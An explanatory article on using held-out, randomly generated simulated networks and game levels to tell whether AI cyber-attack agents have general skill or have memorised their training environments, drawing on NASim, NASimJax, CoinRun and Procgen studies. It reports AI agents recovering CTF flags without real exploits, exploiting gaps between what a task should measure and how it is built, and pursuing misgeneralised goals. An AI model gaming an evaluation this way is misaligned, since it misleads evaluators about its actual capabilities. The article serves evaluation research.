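# Held-out generated environments as a test of general skill in AI cyber-offence agents

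## General skill, remembered solutions and the gap between them

Held-out generated environments are test environments that a program builds at random and that researchers withhold from an AI agent until its training is over. In work on AI cyber-offence, they are mostly small simulated computer networks that the agent must break into. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial, error and reward. It helps researchers tell whether an agent with a good score has learned a general way of attacking networks or has memorised the network it trained on.

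An agent that wins every time on one network has shown only that it can win there. It may be relying on a fixed sequence of moves that suits that network's layout and addresses, and a small change to either could make it fail. Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, report that training and testing on the same problem remains the most common practice in reinforcement learning, including work on automated cyber operations. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) raised the same concern earlier about video-game agents in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, asking whether they were "robustly learning a relevant skill" or roughly memorising particular trajectories.

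### Agents and their tasks

In this literature, an agent is a program that receives an observation at each step, usually a partial one, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the agent reaches its goal or runs out of steps. The solve rate, which some papers call the "win rate", is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal. A general exploit policy is a policy that succeeds on targets the agent has not encountered before.

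The tasks imitate two kinds of human security work. One is the penetration test, which the US standards agency NIST defines in its 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* as a test in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the protections of an application, system or network. Most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. Simulated versions keep this chaining but drop most of the technical detail. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which an episode ends once the agent has the required level of control over a preset group of sensitive machines. Every action carries a penalty, and gaining control of a machine brings a bonus. The agent chooses from a list of possible actions, so even a very good policy in such a simulator discovers no new software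 flaws.

The other task is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a program or system with a deliberate vulnerability that lets a player recover a secret value, the flag. Solving one usually takes some mix of reading code, changing it and using tools. Scoring is easy because the submitted flag either matches or doesn't, which is partly why fixed collections such as Cybench have become a common test for language models.

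Two very different kinds of program attempt these tasks. A typical reinforcement learning agent is a small neural network that starts from random settings and learns inside one simulator. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests, among others, an agent that receives twelve numbers for each available action and scores the actions with a three-layer neural network. Its only knowledge of computers comes from its training. Its developers know exactly which computer networks it has trained on, so they can guarantee that a test network is new to it.

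The developer of a language model agent trains the model on vast amounts of text before anyone shows it a target. An evaluator then connects it to tools or a simulator and gives it written instructions. In the same study, a language model agent had no training on any of the networks and received only the rules of the game, a description of what it had found so far and a record of its last ten actions. But the evaluator seldom knows what the model's training text contained. Many CTF challenges and their solutions are public, and if either is in the training data, the test is contaminated. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of penetration testing with language models, concludes that existing benchmarks make it hard to distinguish attack reasoning from "large scale memory matching".

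### A network drawn at random

The standard way to describe the problem of many possible networks in reinforcement learning is as a contextual decision process. The "context" is whatever determines the specific environment. For an attack agent, that means one particular network, with its machines, connections and software.

1. A generator, meaning a program that produces many environments from a set of parameters, draws a context c from a probability distribution p(c). In practice a number called the seed often fixes the random choices.
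2. The context stays the same for the whole episode. It determines where the agent starts, what its actions do, what it observes and which rewards it can earn. In NASimJax the agent never sees c directly and has to infer what it needs by acting.
3. The agent's rewards over the episode add up to its return, G_0. Many researchers count later rewards for a little less than earlier ones, by multiplying them by a discount factor.
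4. The next episode begins with a fresh draw from p(c).

In NetSecGame, the simulated company network that Lukáš and colleagues used, an agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for each step. Their language model agent took 27.8 steps on average in the episodes it won, so its average return in those episodes was 100 − 27.8 = 72.2.

The aim of training is then to find a policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

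E_{c~p(c)}[E_π[G_0 | c]]

The inner part is the policy's average return on one network c, taken over the chance events of an episode and any randomness in the agent's choices. The outer part averages these returns over networks, weighting each network by its probability under the generator. A perfect route through one network therefore adds very little to the total if the generator can produce thousands of others.

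Testing on a single fixed network is a special case of the same formula, in which p(c) puts all its weight on one context. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a singleton environment. There is no longer an average over contexts, so the test does not penalise memorising. Nyberg and colleagues note that the best policy for a wide range of problems need not be the best for each one, so an agent with general skill may well do worse on a given network than an agent that has memorised it.

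### The generalisation gap

To measure how far a policy depends on its training networks, researchers divide the contexts into a training set and a held-out set, which they use only for testing. Write R(π, C) for the average return, or the solve rate, of policy π over a set of contexts C. The generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

Lukáš and colleagues supply a stark example. They trained agents on five versions of one company network and tested them on a sixth, which had the same machines, services and firewall rules under different addresses. DDQN, a reinforcement learning agent that takes in the state of the game through a ready-made text encoder, won every episode on all five training versions and none on the sixth. LLM-BERT is a hybrid: a language model analyses the situation, and smaller models that learned from recordings of play on the five training versions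 choose the action. It won 52.2% of episodes on one of the training versions and 51.6% on the new one. In percentage points, the gaps are

DDQN: 100 − 0 = 100; LLM-BERT: 52.2 − 51.6 = 0.6.

DDQN led by nearly 48 points on training scores, but on the unfamiliar version it did worse than an agent that picked its actions at random, which won 6% of the time.

A small gap can mislead too. Kirk and colleagues point out that a random policy will probably have a gap of zero, because it is equally bad everywhere. The held-out contexts may be easier or harder than the training ones, and the difference in scores means little if their rewards are on different scales. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score, never in place of it. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. LLM-BERT's solve rate changed by only 0.6 points on the new version, but its average number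 of steps rose from 39.7 to 57.7. Its mean return fell by 19 points, from 12.5 to −6.5, although returns varied a great deal between episodes.

Nyberg and colleagues trained an attacker that had both a good test score and a small gap between its training and test scores. They produced 30 variants of one network by choosing random subsets of its machines, then trained on 15 variants and tested on the other 15. All the returns are negative because the attacker loses points for unnecessary steps. The mean return was −288 on the training variants and −301 on the held-out ones, a gap of 13, and a statistical test supported the conclusion that the true gap was below 30. The best of three simple search methods scored −717 on the held-out variants. This is fair evidence against memorisation of single variants, but all 30 came from one parent network, so the result doesn't extend to networks of another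 design.

### New draws, new settings and further learning

An environment can be "unseen" in several ways, and results for one do not carry over to another. In an in-distribution test, the held-out instances come from the same generator settings as the training instances and differ only in their random draws. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a study of video-game agents, used this arrangement because it makes the gap between training and test scores easy to interpret. Since both sets of levels come from one distribution, the gap measures overfitting, or learning the training levels too specifically.

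An out-of-distribution test changes the settings. Simon and colleagues can, for example, make connections between parts of a network denser or put vulnerable software on more machines. A policy may pass the in-distribution test and fail this one, because its behaviour may suit the networks the old settings tend to produce but few others.

Researchers who control a generator's settings individually can specify more exactly how test environments differ from training ones. For example, a generator might have one setting for network size and another for connection density. A test network may lie inside the training range on both. It may pair a size and a density that each occurred in training but never together, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. Or it may be larger or denser than anything in training, which is extrapolation. Choosing only a seed doesn't give researchers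 this control. Kirk and colleagues regard held-out seeds as a weak test of generalisation when the agent has trained on nearly all the others, useful for little more than ruling out memorisation.

The boundary between the two kinds of test depends partly on how one describes the generator. Lukáš and colleagues treat new addresses as a shift in distribution because their agents had trained on five fixed address ranges. If a generator had drawn addresses at random throughout training, the sixth network would have been another draw from the training distribution.

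Tests also differ in whether the agent may keep learning. In a zero-shot test, researchers freeze the policy before it meets the held-out instances, because practice on a test network would turn it into a training network. Kirk and colleagues still let a policy adapt within an episode, using everything it has observed since the episode began, as long as it carries nothing over to the next attempt. Other tests deliberately allow more. Lukáš and colleagues included "meta-learning" agents, which are trained to adjust quickly to a new task, and one of these played 150 practice episodes on the unseen network before the scored episodes began. Its score measures how fast it learns from practice on that network, so a ranking that includes it alongside frozen policies should note the difference.

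### Why evaluators of dangerous capability care

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's work on evaluation statistics, distinguishes two measures that a single percentage can conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a given benchmark. Generalised accuracy is performance across all similar questions, and its margin of error is larger because the benchmark is only a sample of them. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure without differing significantly on the second. Claims that an AI system has dangerous cyber skills nearly always concern generalised accuracy, because they are about what the system could do to targets outside the test. If a model has already seen the benchmark's questions, a wider margin of error will not correct the estimate, because those questions no longer fairly represent unfamiliar ones.

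Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discuss agents that exploit a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it. They argue that if models can raise their scores without improving at the skill being tested, the scores become less useful for real-world decisions.

An agent can recover a flag in a CTF challenge without exploiting the target. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined records of 1,435 attempts by six language models on 240 challenges. The records showed a real exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. The rest included flags that models remembered, found exposed in the environment or worked out in their reasoning. Keeping a challenge out of the training data would stop a model from remembering the answer, but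 not from finding an exposed flag.

Evaluators can also underestimate the risk from an agent with a low zero-shot score. The score measures how the agent performs on a target it has not trained on, but some attackers would practise first. Lukáš and colleagues observe that a trial-and-error learner suits an attacker who can rehearse repeatedly on infrastructure resembling the eventual target. A memorised solution is still useful to that attacker if the replica is close enough. DDQN's results suggest that some agents would need a very close replica, because changing only the addresses cut its solve rate from 100% to zero.

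## What generated game levels showed about memorisation

Reinforcement learning researchers first measured memorisation on a large scale in video games. For years their standard benchmark was a collection of Atari games, and they usually scored an agent on the game it had trained on. Several groups had started to separate training from testing by 2018, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. One benchmark split the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into training and test sets, although agents could practise on the test levels for up to a million steps. Sonic had few training levels, and Cobbe and colleagues later wrote that agents struggled to generalise from them, which made progress hard to measure. A generator avoids this problem by producing as many levels as researchers want.

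### CoinRun

The 2018 study introduced CoinRun, a game with generated levels. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a single coin at the far right while avoiding obstacles and moving enemies. Only the coin earns a reward. The episode ends when the character dies, collects the coin or has taken 1,000 steps. Each level comes from one of 2^32 seeds (about 4.3 billion), so researchers can train an agent on thousands of levels and still have plenty it has never seen.

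The main experiment varied the number of training levels. Eight agents trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth got a new level in every episode. All nine trained for 256 million steps, so an agent with few levels replayed each one many times. The researchers then tested each agent over 10,000 episodes with no further learning. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and used two neural networks, a small one with three layers and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the average percentage of levels solved.

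| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, held-out levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

When trained on 100 levels, both agents solved more than 99% of those levels but only about two thirds of the held-out ones. IMPALA-CNN's generalisation gap fell from 32.8 points at 100 training levels to 18.9 at 500 and 1.8 at 4,000. The small network's gap fell by 31 points between 100 and 16,000 levels, to 1.7 points. About 21 points of that fall came from a better held-out score and 10 from a lower training score.

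The number of levels needed depends heavily on the game. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of held-out ones, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins per level, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The rise is odd, because in most machine learning a larger training set makes the training score worse. The study's explanation is that a varied set of levels works as a curriculum, so skills learned on some training levels help with others.

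The researchers also tried to reduce memorisation in agents trained on only 500 levels. Making the agents' actions more random during training helped more than standard remedies such as altering the images or switching off random parts of the network. But an earlier study of maze agents found that random starting positions and randomly repeated actions often failed to prevent memorisation.

### The Procgen protocol

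Procgen extended the idea to 16 games, including CoinRun, a maze, a space shooter and Heist, in which the player collects keys to reach a locked-up gem. The seed determines a level's layout, its artwork and the position of its objects. The same actions on the same level always have the same result, so a memorised sequence of moves will work every time on a training level.

Cobbe and colleagues set out a standard way of running the test:

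1. Researchers choose a game and one of two difficulty settings. The easy setting needs roughly an eighth of the computing power.
2. They fix a finite training set, with 500 levels for the hard setting or 200 for the easy one.
3. They train an agent on those levels, normally for 200 million steps on hard or 25 million on easy.
4. They test it zero-shot on levels from the game's full distribution, nearly all of which are new to it.
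5. To average across games, they rescale each mean return R to (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R_max is roughly the best achievable return, and R_min is the return of an agent trained with its view of the screen blanked out. For CoinRun, R_max is 10 and R_min is 5, so a mean return of 7.5 is normalised to (7.5 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.5. The coin is worth 10, so an R_min of 5 means that the blind agent gets it in about half of all levels.

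The figure of 500 levels is a compromise, because it lies near the point where agents begin to generalise and larger experiments cost too much to run routinely. Recent papers still limit the number of training levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) used 200 per game for agents that practised inside a learned model of the game. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trained on the first 200 levels and tested on all later ones, so the two sets did not overlap.

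When Cobbe and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels, agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game. Closing the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games the training score also rose once the set was large enough, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms.

They also reproduced the older style of training, in which an agent plays the same levels in the same order. Each episode began at level one, and the agent moved on when it completed a level. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, though they rarely got past the twentieth. Their training scores improved steadily, but when the researchers put levels in a random order for the test, the scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

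### When both scores are poor

In some Procgen games, the gap between training and held-out levels was small only because the agent did badly on both. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) made this easier to detect by also scoring random play on the same levels. Its agents trained on 200 easy levels, and most trained for 8 million steps instead of the usual 25 million. The table shows mean returns.

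| Game and training budget | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap | Random play on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, 8 million steps | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.28 |
| Miner, 8 million steps | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 1.17 |
| Heist, 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 |
| Heist, 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.15 |

CoinRun has almost no gap between training and held-out scores, but the agents got the coin in only 57% of levels. They did better than random play, but barely better than Procgen's blind agent. In Miner, a digging game, the gap is far larger, yet the held-out score is about five times that of random play. Heist has nearly the same gap as Miner at 8 million steps, but the agents did no better than chance on its held-out levels.

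Longer training did not help in Heist. At 25 million steps, the agents solved 69% of their training levels and 30% of held-out ones, compared with 32% for random play. Keshari also ran many more copies of the game in parallel for the longer runs, so the extra steps may not explain the whole change. In the original Procgen experiments, the held-out score for easy Heist also ended up close to random play.

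The scores also depend on how the tester chooses actions from a policy. These policies assign a probability to each action, and the tester can sample from those probabilities or always take the most likely action. In Miner, sampling gave a held-out return of 5.93, while always taking the most likely action gave 0.60, which is worse than random play. In Heist after 8 million steps, always taking the most likely action gave 1.16 on training levels and 0.45 on held-out ones. Random play beats both scores, so the small gap of 0.71 between them is not good evidence of general skill. Keshari checked the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects and found eleven that tested on held-out levels. All eleven sampled when testing agents of this type, but in nine the evaluation code contained no explicit choice of method.

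These experiments covered eight games and one training algorithm, mostly with three training runs for each of two networks. Beating the random-play score shows only that an agent has learned something that carries over to new levels, which may be very little.

### The 2020 competition

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that used Procgen to compare training methods. Teams submitted their training code, and the organisers ran it on the 16 public games and on four that the teams had never seen. The unseen games made it harder to tune a method to the known ones. The organisers trained a separate agent for each game, so the competition did not test whether an agent could carry its skill from one game to another.

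The ten finalists competed in two tracks. Both allowed 8 million training steps and tested agents on 1,000 randomly drawn levels per game. One track limited training to 200 levels and the other had no limit. The winning team's average rescaled score was 0.61 with 200 levels and 0.77 with unlimited levels. The organisers' baseline, a standard algorithm called PPO, scored 0.20 and 0.37. These differences measure how much limiting the training levels lowered each method's test score, not the generalisation gap between training and test scores.

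The ranking changed a good deal between tracks. One entrant came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, while the team MSRL went from seventh to second. MSRL used the same basic algorithm as the baseline, but raised the 200-level score from 0.20 to 0.53 by tuning the algorithm's settings and network size and by penalising large network weights. So a poor held-out score may reflect poor tuning, and is only weak evidence that the method can't do the task.

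### Choosing which levels to train on

The usual protocol picks training levels with equal probability. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced a method that returns more often to levels from which the agent seems to have the most left to learn. The best-known version favours levels where the agent's forecast of its future reward is furthest off. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that this significantly reduced the gap in 7 of the 16 Procgen games, and in 10 when combined with a method that alters the images during training.

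Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*. To use a memorised solution, an agent has to recognise which level it is in. Their example is a maze agent that sees only the squares next to it. If a new maze looks the same as a training maze from the starting square, the agent may take the route it learned for the old maze and fail.

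Researchers can measure this kind of recognition. *DRED* (2024), a follow-up study, describes fitting a simple classifier that tries to predict the current level from activity in the agent's last hidden layer. In the Procgen experiments of Garcin and colleagues, agents whose internal activity carried more information about the level tended to have larger gaps. They build on a mathematical bound from earlier work:

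GenGap(π) ≤ √(2D² × MI / |L|)

Here |L| is the number of training levels, and D is the width of the range of possible returns. MI is mutual information, which measures how much the policy's behaviour reveals about which training level it is in, summed over the levels. If MI stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound. The actual gap can be much smaller than the bound.

The forecast-error method lowers MI because an agent that has memorised a level can predict its reward there very accurately, and the method then gives that level less training time. Garcin and colleagues also tried choosing levels directly to keep MI low. This produced the smallest gap, but the agents learned so much less that they performed worse overall.

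Generating extra training levels is another way to discourage memorisation, but the new levels may not resemble those of the original task. Some methods shifted the training distribution so far that agents did worse on that task. When Garcin and colleagues generated levels that stayed close to the originals, agents achieved 1.25 times the returns of the next-best method on held-out levels.

### A shortcut that works on every level

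In all of these tests, the held-out levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so a policy can rely on any pattern the generator puts into every level and still pass. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, all with the coin in its usual place against the end wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the hazards and reached the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin. Memorisation of individual levels is an unlikely explanation, because the agents had trained on ten times as many levels as it took to close the gap between training and test performance in the Procgen experiments.

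The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An ordinary held-out test can reveal a failure of capability, but it can't reveal this shortcut, because going to the end of the level and going to the coin earn the same reward on every level in the test.

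The problem may not be obvious from the solve rate even when the coin is moved. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The researchers thought the remaining 3.63 points might reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. They work partly for a company that was promoting its own solution to the problem, but these two figures don't depend on that solution. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their trained agents with an agent that treats the coin as invisible. The trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have had some influence.

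The agents could have learned to head for the end wall rather than simply to go right, since the coin always stood beside that wall in the training levels. When the researchers made the wall passable, agents that reached it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate when the agent was just short of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The part that chose moves and the part that estimated reward had therefore learned different shortcuts, neither of which depended on the coin.

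The original 100,000 training levels varied in many ways, but never in the position of the coin. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

Agents can also learn shortcuts that don't depend on a fixed place. Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist so that agents collected keys and earned a reward for each chest they opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. In the test levels this ratio was reversed and half the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. A network generator could create the same kind of problem if, for example,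 its training networks never included a case where a usually useful step was unnecessary.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can still settle on the shortcut when the generator produces some levels where it fails, if those levels are rare enough. If returns run from 0 to 1 and the shortcut works perfectly except on 1% of levels, where it earns nothing, a policy that follows it averages at most 0.01 below the best possible return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may therefore end there. The shortcut would also be hard to notice in a held-out test from the same generator, because only about ten of 1,000 levels would expose it, lowering the solve rate by about one percentage point.

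In experiments with three grid games, agents that trained on randomly drawn levels kept following the shortcut until the revealing levels made up around 10% of the training levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results in most cases by training on levels with high regret, meaning those on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In a maze game, every version of this approach learned to seek the cheese rather than the corner when 99% of levels had the cheese in that corner. The approach depends on a good estimate of the best possible return, and in a game with keys and chests, poor estimates made one version do worse than random selection. It also can't select revealing levels if the generator never produces them. One version overcame this by editing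 levels, but only when its edits could create revealing ones.

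## How simulated networks are generated and held out

Many simulators for training network attackers are based on either NASim (the Network Attack Simulator, 2019) or CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021. At first, researchers usually trained and tested an agent on a single fixed network. Newer simulators generate networks at random, so researchers can hold some out for testing, but all the networks from a given generator share certain features.

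### Hosts, actions and rewards

*Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz and Kurniawati, 2019) introduced the simulator NASim. A NASim network consists of machines, called hosts, grouped into subnets with firewalls between them. Each host runs one or more services, meaning software that communicates over the network. NASim includes only services that the attacker knows how to exploit, and each service has one matching exploit. An exploit in NASim is just an entry in a list of actions, with a target, a cost and a probability of success.

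In this first version the agent could do two things to a host: scan it to learn which services it ran, or try an exploit. The simulator works out the result of an exploit as follows:

1. It checks whether the agent can reach the target. The target's subnet must be open to the outside, or the agent must already control a host in that subnet or a neighbouring one.
2. It checks that the target runs the right service and that the firewall lets the traffic through.
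3. It decides at random whether the exploit works, using the exploit's success probability.
4. The agent receives the value of any host it has newly taken over, minus the cost of the action.

Schwartz and Kurniawati's three main test networks each had 16 hosts. Two were sensitive and worth 10 points each, every action subtracted one point, and the agent had to take over at least three hosts to reach both sensitive ones. The best possible return was therefore 2 × 10 − 3 × 1 = 17. A single scan would lower that to 16, so an agent can count on scoring 17 only if it already knows the network. The trained agents' best runs scored between 15 and 17.

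Later versions of NASim have separate scans for a host's operating system, services, local processes and neighbours. They also add privilege escalation, which turns limited access to a host into full control. NASim's documentation page *Benchmark Scenarios* gives the number of actions as hosts × (exploits + escalations + 4 scans). For a 16-host network with five exploits and three escalations, that is 16 × (5 + 3 + 4) = 192. Larger networks have more actions, but always of the same few kinds.

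Several newer simulators, including NASimEmu and NASimJax, give the agent only a partial view of the network, so it has to discover the rest by scanning. In the 2019 experiments, by contrast, the agent had every host's address and all the connections between subnets. Current versions of NASim can hide the connections, but according to NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations*, the action list still contains every host's address.

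### Why early agents had only one network

One technical reason was that a standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. NASim's developers put all the addresses in the action list to keep its length constant. The original CyberBattleSim had a similar difficulty. According to *DRL Agent Spaces*, the documentation of the later C-CyberBattleSim, the original joined the descriptions of all hosts into one array. The array's length depended on the size of the network, and its contents depended on the order of the hosts. Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment (2025), in *Scalable and Generalizable RL Agents for Attack Path Discovery*, argue that such representations forced researchers to retrain their agents for each network.

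The other reason was that one network was enough to answer the question researchers were asking. Schwartz and Kurniawati wanted to know whether reinforcement learning could find a route through a network at all. NASim had a generator from the start, but they used it mainly to see how performance changed with problem size. For each size they generated ten networks, trained a new agent on each for two minutes, and scored each agent on the network it had trained on.

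They also tested how general their approach was by training separate agents on three layouts. Success on all three shows that the learning algorithm can cope with several networks, but it is no evidence that a policy learned on one of them would work on another. One layout was also so easy that an agent choosing actions at random solved it in 97% of runs.

Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), which introduced CyberBattleSim, describes the problem of memorisation. The best route through its example network takes about 20 actions, while a human needs about 50 on a first attempt. Someone who plays the same network repeatedly can remember the right sequence, and Microsoft pointed out that an agent can too, even if it sees only part of the network.

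Its researchers therefore trained an agent on a network of size 4 and tested it on one of size 10, then did the reverse. Such a test can catch an agent that relies on host numbering or network size. But the networks shared a structure, so an agent that relied on it could still pass.

Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) found in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* that earlier studies of attackers with a partial view of the network typically tested them on fixed layouts. Their simulator, StochNASim, generates a new network of five to eight hosts for each episode.

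### NASimEmu's three kinds of scenario

Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023), in *NASimEmu*, argue that researchers should score agents on networks they have not trained on, because a real attacker would know little about a target's layout in advance. NASimEmu combines a modified version of NASim with an emulator, which runs the same kinds of network on virtual machines. Its simulator creates networks from descriptions called scenarios, which come in three kinds:

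- A static scenario specifies the whole network, including the software on every host. If researchers train and test on the same one, they can't distinguish skill from memory.
- A random scenario specifies only general parameters, such as the size of the network and the number of exploits, and leaves the rest to chance. Its networks vary the most, but they may not resemble those of any real organisation.
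- A dynamic scenario represents a typical kind of network, such as a university's. The layout of the subnets stays fixed, as do the lists of possible software and exploits. The number of hosts in each subnet and the software on each host vary. The scenario also sets the chance that a host in a given subnet is sensitive.

Every instance of a dynamic scenario has the same layout, so testing on a new instance of a familiar scenario can show whether an agent depends on a particular number of hosts or on which host runs what, but not whether it depends on the layout. Janisch and colleagues therefore trained agents on some scenarios and tested them on others. In one experiment, the training networks had one or two subnets behind the entry point, with at most five hosts in each. The test networks had three main subnets, some with up to ten hosts, and in one of the two test scenarios the attacker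 started from a different place. Size, layout and sometimes the starting point changed together, so a poor score would not show which change caused it.

NASimEmu also shuffles the identifying numbers of hosts and subnets at the start of every episode. Host 7 might be a web server in one episode and hold sensitive data in the next, so an agent gains nothing by remembering its number. This targets the weakness of the DDQN agent described earlier, which failed when only the addresses changed. But the shuffling also happens during training, so a good test score can't show whether the same learning method would have memorised fixed addresses. Shuffling also doesn't remove every other clue. One agent in the study received the order in which it had discovered the hosts, which may indicate what a host is for if the layout is fixed.

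NASimEmu's networks are not always solvable. Some sensitive hosts may be out of reach, and one scenario has none, so the best an agent can do is recognise this and stop. The simulator does not signal when the task is finished, so the agent has to end the episode itself, although Janisch and colleagues stopped their episodes after 20 steps. This design can test whether an agent gives up when it should, unlike a simulator that ends the episode on success.

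But this makes scores harder to interpret. A low return may mean that the agent played badly or that little reward was available in the network. Janisch and colleagues warn that returns on their training and test scenarios are not comparable, so the difference between them is not a meaningful generalisation gap.

### NASimJax's generator

Simon and colleagues designed NASimJax to train and test agents on whole distributions of networks. Its generator has six main parameters. Two set the number of hosts and subnets. Topology density is the probability that one subnet connects to another. Service density and process density control how common exploitable software is. Services provide a way into a host, and processes provide a way to gain full control of it. Sensitive-host density is the probability that a given host is a target.

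The table shows the three configurations used in the experiments. Each has three vulnerable services, three vulnerable processes and two operating systems, with service and process densities of 0.7.

| Hosts | Subnets | Sensitive-host density | Step limit | Actions in the list | Range of topology densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 0.20 | 300 | 256 | 0.06–0.24 |
| 26 | 10 | 0.15 | 300 | 416 | 0.04–0.20 |
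| 40 | 16 | 0.15 | 500 | 640 | 0.03–0.15 |

The generator distributes the hosts among the subnets at random, assigns their software and marks some as sensitive. It then generates the connections between subnets. A connection may work in only one direction, and some subnets may be unreachable. Two networks of 40 hosts can therefore differ greatly in how many hosts the agent can attack. A higher topology density usually increases that number.

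Unlike NASimEmu, NASimJax guarantees that every network has a solution. The generator ensures that each subnet has at least one host with an exploitable service, so the agent can get into any subnet it can reach. It also ensures that each sensitive host has at least one exploitable service and one exploitable process. If a required service or process is missing, the generator adds only what is needed. Some training methods edit existing networks. If an edit cuts off the only subnet that contains sensitive hosts, the program chooses a new target that the agent can reach.

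These checks make solve rates easier to compare, because an agent never fails due to an impossible task. But they also mean that the agent never meets a well-secured target. It can safely assume that every sensitive host has a way in, so a host with no exploitable service is not sensitive. That assumption is unsafe in a real organisation, but an agent that relies on it would not score worse on more networks from the same generator.

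Researchers can hold out networks by changing either the seed or the parameters. A new seed can expose an agent that has memorised particular networks or routes, but not one that relies on, for example, the usual number of reachable hosts.

Simon and colleagues tested policies on changed parameters by training each one at a single topology density and testing it at five, using 50 networks for each density. They used only three of the five densities for training. Denser networks tend to involve more hosts and need longer attacks, so a policy may do worse on them because they are harder, even if it generalises well. The experiment allows a partial check on this at the three training densities, where a policy trained at that density faced the same 50 test networks as policies trained at other densities. If it does much better than a policy trained at another density, the difficulty of the networks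 can't explain the gap.

Topology density was the only parameter that differed between training and testing. The results therefore can't show how a policy would perform if vulnerable software became rarer or the number of hosts changed.

C-CyberBattleSim, Terranova and colleagues' successor to CyberBattleSim, draws each network's parameters from ranges, such as 10 to 100 hosts, and then calculates the network's complexity (*Scenario Generation*). The least complex networks go into the training set and the most complex into the test set. This split is a demanding test of whether skills extend to harder networks. But because the test networks are both new and harder, a large gap between training and test scores is not good evidence of memorisation.

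### Patterns in every network

A policy can pass any of these tests by relying on a pattern that never changes, like the position of the coin in CoinRun. In NASimJax, the attacker always starts alone in a subnet that represents the internet. From there it can communicate only with the "demilitarised zone" (DMZ), a buffer between the outside world and the internal network. Every attack must therefore begin by breaking into the DMZ, whatever the seed or densities, so the test can't show whether an agent could attack from a different starting point. NASimEmu covers this case better, because one of its test scenarios starts the attacker in the subnet for ordinary users.

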